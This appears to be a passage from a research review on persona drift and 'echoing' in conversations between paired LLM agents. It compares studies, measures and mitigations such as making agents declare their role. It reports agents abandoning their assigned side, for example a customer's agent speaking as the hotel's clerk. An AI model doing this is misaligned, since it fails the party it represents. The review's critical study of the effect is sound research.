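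The comparison between customers and sellers is not quite fair, though, because the customers' models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had by far the highest rate of echoing, while the researchers chose the three seller models partly for their low rates. Showing that customers are more prone to echoing would require each model to play both roles equally often. Pairing two customer agents would also help to separate imitation from default behavior, because an agent that still offered to make a booking could not have picked up the seller's role from its partner.

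### Whether echoing comes from length or from closing a deal

The first echo came at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that lasted about 9.6 turns. If the risk of echoing had been the same at every turn, the first echo would have come around turn 5 on average, so the risk rose towards the end. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect the agents' attention to their instructions had decayed.

But agents also have different tasks at the end of a negotiation than at the beginning. They settle the terms, confirm the order and exchange thanks, which is when a customer can most easily sound like a clerk. The customer's agent that welcomed the hotel to its own premises did so after the booking was complete. An experimenter could separate the effect of length from that of the deal's stage by prolonging the haggling, or by starting some conversations just before the confirmation.

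Conversations with echoing averaged 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for those without. This is weak evidence that length causes echoing, because echoing can also lengthen a conversation, as when an agent adds a turn by asking whether it can help with anything else.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 don't fit the pattern, because their few echoes came early. Their echoing rates are close to the judge's false-alarm rate, so some of these cases may not be echoing. False alarms could occur at any point in a conversation, which would lower the average turn at which echoing is detected.

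### Making an agent declare its role

Echoing fell to about 9% when each agent had to fill in two fields for every reply, one with a short description of its own role and one with the message. The program passed only the message to the partner.

That is a large improvement on the rates of 30% or more in the rest of the study, but the results are not directly comparable because the test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The Gemini models could not combine the format with their tools, so the test excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rate had been around 70%. It still included GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which had seldom echoed.

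The researchers also tried a similar method, which failed. Every few turns, they added a reminder of the agent's role to the end of its own last message in its context. Some agents copied the reminder into their replies, where the partner could see it, and the added text often increased the confusion. Both methods put much the same words into the agent's context, but in the successful one the agent states its role just before writing its message, while the failed reminder followed a message the agent had already written, possibly in the wrong role.

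Correct labels did not prevent echoing here, although they did in Luo and Laban's study. The code for the failed reminder looks for the agent's last message under the assistant's label, which suggests that each agent's history already labeled that agent's messages as its own.

### Assigned personalities in short debates

The debates that Bhandari and colleagues ran come closer to the original experiment, since the agents had Big Five traits. GPT-4o matched its assigned agreeableness less closely when it debated DeepSeek, but its partner's personality may not explain this, because it is unclear whether the two agents' personalities differed. Bhandari and colleagues write that each agent had a distinct profile, yet their diagram and three sample debates show one list of traits for both speakers. If every pair shared a list, there was no difference between the agents' assigned personalities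 that could shrink.

The researchers also ran 100 debates without assigned traits. The judges saw GPT-4o as open and conscientious in all of them and as agreeable in 97%, so they would have recognised nearly every "high" speaker on these traits even if the prompts had done nothing. Low openness is a better test of whether the prompts worked. In debates between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the judge recognised it in 31% of cases for one speaker and 15% for the other, compared with 0% and 3% without a persona. The prompts had some effect, but most agents assigned low openness still came across as open, so two agents with opposite levels of openness would often have looked alike from the start.

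The judges were not very reliable either. Their agreement with one another was lowest for extraversion and did not exceed 0.70 for any trait, where 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-4o judged 1,000 essays by people with known personality scores, it was right 53.5% to 58.6% of the time, depending on the trait. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

The debates can't show whether convergence grew over time, because the judging and the word counts both combined each agent's four messages into one text. Each request to a model also began with the list of traits, and there were so few messages that the traits' influence had little chance to weaken.

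### An early test of nine models

Before these studies, the main comparison of models in long two-way conversations was *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 36 questions about life, values and feelings from a 1997 experiment on closeness between strangers, and had two agents answer each in turn. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and seven open models from the Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2 families. After questions 12, 24 and 36, the agents filled in 14 psychological questionnaires with the conversation still in their context.

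Choi and colleagues concluded that larger models drift more. They counted how many of 40 questionnaire scores showed no statistically significant change. The count was 23 for the smallest Llama model but only 6 and 7 for the two larger ones. It fell with size from 27 to 19 in the Mixtral family and from 20 to 16 in the Qwen family. It was 7 for GPT-3.5 and 5 for GPT-4o.

Their reading of the transcripts suggests that the small models may have seemed stable because they never took on a character. Small models often said they were an AI with no personal life, which left them little to contradict. Larger models invented memories and regrets, then treated them as facts about themselves. Another weakness of the measure is that a model whose answers vary at random will show fewer significant changes than one whose answers are precise. Later work does not support a general rule about size. Large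 models lost less of their personas than small ones in the very long dialogues that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied, and the two Llama models in the echoing study had nearly the same rate.

None of this shows convergence, because the agents in the main test had no personas. In a second test, Choi and colleagues gave personas to GPT-4o and the largest Llama model, but paired similar characters to avoid the effect that Frisch and Giulianelli had reported. The personas made Llama's scores more stable but did little to stabilize GPT-4o's. Depending on the type of persona, Llama kept 16 or 10 of its 40 scores stable, and GPT-4o kept 2 or 6.

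### Several models, but no repeated effect

The main studies of paired agents differ in nearly everything that an experimenter can vary.

| Study | Models | Length | Contrast between agents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | One story read, one written | Creative and analytical personas | Word counts and questionnaires | Classifier accuracy fell from 98.5% to 66.15%; questionnaires gave little sign of convergence |
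| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 | 8 rounds | Different instructions | Probe questions | Agents lost their own instruction; Llama 2 partly took up its partner's |
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | Nine | 36 questions, answered by both | None, or similar personas | 14 questionnaires | Most scores changed; no test of convergence |
| Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025 | GPT-4o | Compared in 200-word sections | Styles of speaking | Grammatical rules | Sentence structure grew more similar |
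| Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2025 | Nine, in 22 variants | About 9 turns | Customer and seller | Judge model looking for echoing | 5% to 70% of conversations |
| Bhandari and colleagues, 2025 | Four, in three pairings | 8 turns | Big Five traits, perhaps the same for both | Judge models and word counts | Trait expression varied with the partner |
| Luo and Laban, 2026 | Three, in nine pairings | Up to 20 turns | Client and responder | People looking for echoing | 9% to 82%, but none after relabelling |
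| Ko and Geiping, 2026 | Ten, from six developers | 20 turns | Supporter and opponent | Embeddings and judged agreement | Most mixed pairs ended closer than in self-play |
| Simhi and colleagues, 2026 | Three open models | 10 rounds | Opposed dispositions | Choice between two options | Agreement rose in all three |

Researchers have found some form of convergence in models from every large developer they have tested, but these findings do not amount to replications of one effect. GPT-4o's grammar shifted towards its partner's, a Gemini agent playing a customer spoke for a hotel, and Ministral changed its vote. These changes may have nothing in common except that each narrowed a gap between the agents. A replication would keep the personas, task and measure the same and change only the model.

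By that standard, only some results repeat, and mostly within a single study. Simhi and colleagues used one procedure on three models and found a similar pattern of rising agreement in a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Echoing has better support, since two separate groups found it with different prompts and tasks. The causes may differ, though, because relabelling the messages removed echoing in one study, while correct labels apparently failed to prevent it in the other.

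The evidence is weakest for the blending of contrasting personalities, the result that made the creative and analytical agents well known. It came from one GPT model, and nobody has repeated the test on a second. It also concerned vocabulary much more than self-description. Citations can make the result seem broader, as when Choi and colleagues write that GPT models "tend to adopt one another's persona".

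Differences between models are also too large for a single average to be very informative. In the echoing study, the worst model's rate was about 14 times the best one's. Testing only GPT-5 would have made echoing look very rare, while testing only Gemini 2.5 Flash would have made it look nearly inevitable. The pairing also matters, as the debates between different models showed.

### Does the gap keep shrinking?

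Even the clearest studies give mixed evidence on whether convergence grows with longer dialogue. Llama 2 agents drifted over all eight rounds, and GPT-4o's personas grew steadily closer in sentence structure, but speakers in real ChatGPT conversations showed no consistent trend in how readily they adapted.

Some measures of convergence must rise with conversation length even if the agents never become more prone to converge. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of echoing at each of its turns. The chance that it has echoed at least once is 23% after five turns, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. Echoing would therefore appear in many more long conversations than short ones, although the risk per turn stayed the same. To establish that length itself makes echoing more likely, researchers would have to show that the risk per turn rises among agents that have not yet echoed. The late onset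 in the Salesforce study suggests such a rise, but late turns are also closing turns, which could explain it instead.

The rise in agreement that Simhi and colleagues observed has another built-in cause. They analysed only pairs that began in disagreement, and each agent could choose only A or B, so if one agent changed its answer for any reason, it would then agree with its partner. Two agents that ignored each other and chose at random would agree half the time, so some rise from zero would occur without any influence. Ministral's and Qwen's pairs ended well above that level, but Gemma's stayed below it, so Gemma's rise is weaker evidence of persuasion. Having an agent reconsider the same question for ten rounds without a partner would show how many changes came from reconsideration alone. In all three models the rise also slowed over the rounds, as the two-state model predicts.

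Much longer records exist for single agents. In *ContextEcho* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues examined programmers' real sessions with coding agents, the longest of which ran to thousands of steps. To avoid disturbing the session, they copied an agent's context at various points and asked the copy unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model that normally says it has no preferences might then answer "Python". To control for length, they asked the same questions after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler.

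A judge model rated how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop had often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not steadily increase after that. Content from an unrelated session had a comparable effect. In this case, the type of text in the context mattered more than the amount, and the models moved away from their default character instead of settling back into it.

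A coding session has no second persona, so these results can't show whether two agents grow more alike. They do show that a long conversation doesn't always produce a large drift. In the ADHD conversations, by contrast, personas were still weakening after 28 messages, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw losses accumulate over a hundred rounds. Those studies tracked a character assigned by the prompt, whereas the coding results track the model's ordinary manner.

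### The newest models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of contrasting personas in paired dialogue on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The newest study of this kind, by Simhi and colleagues in October, mainly tested three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. In related research, two recent large models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were among those that lost much of an assigned ADHD persona, but their partner was neutral.

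Group debates give another hint that newer systems still differ. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents from six model families drafted and voted on constitutions, and one persona, the Hegemon, was supposed to be adversarial. When Mistral's or Elephant's models played the Hegemon, it voted for every provision in every session. These models may never have taken on the persona, so this is better evidence of differences between models than of convergence during a debate.

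Newer models do not always echo less. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 echoed much less than the older GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed about six times as often as the older Llama 3.1. A later release date alone is therefore no reason to expect GPT-6 or Gemini 4 to stay in role.
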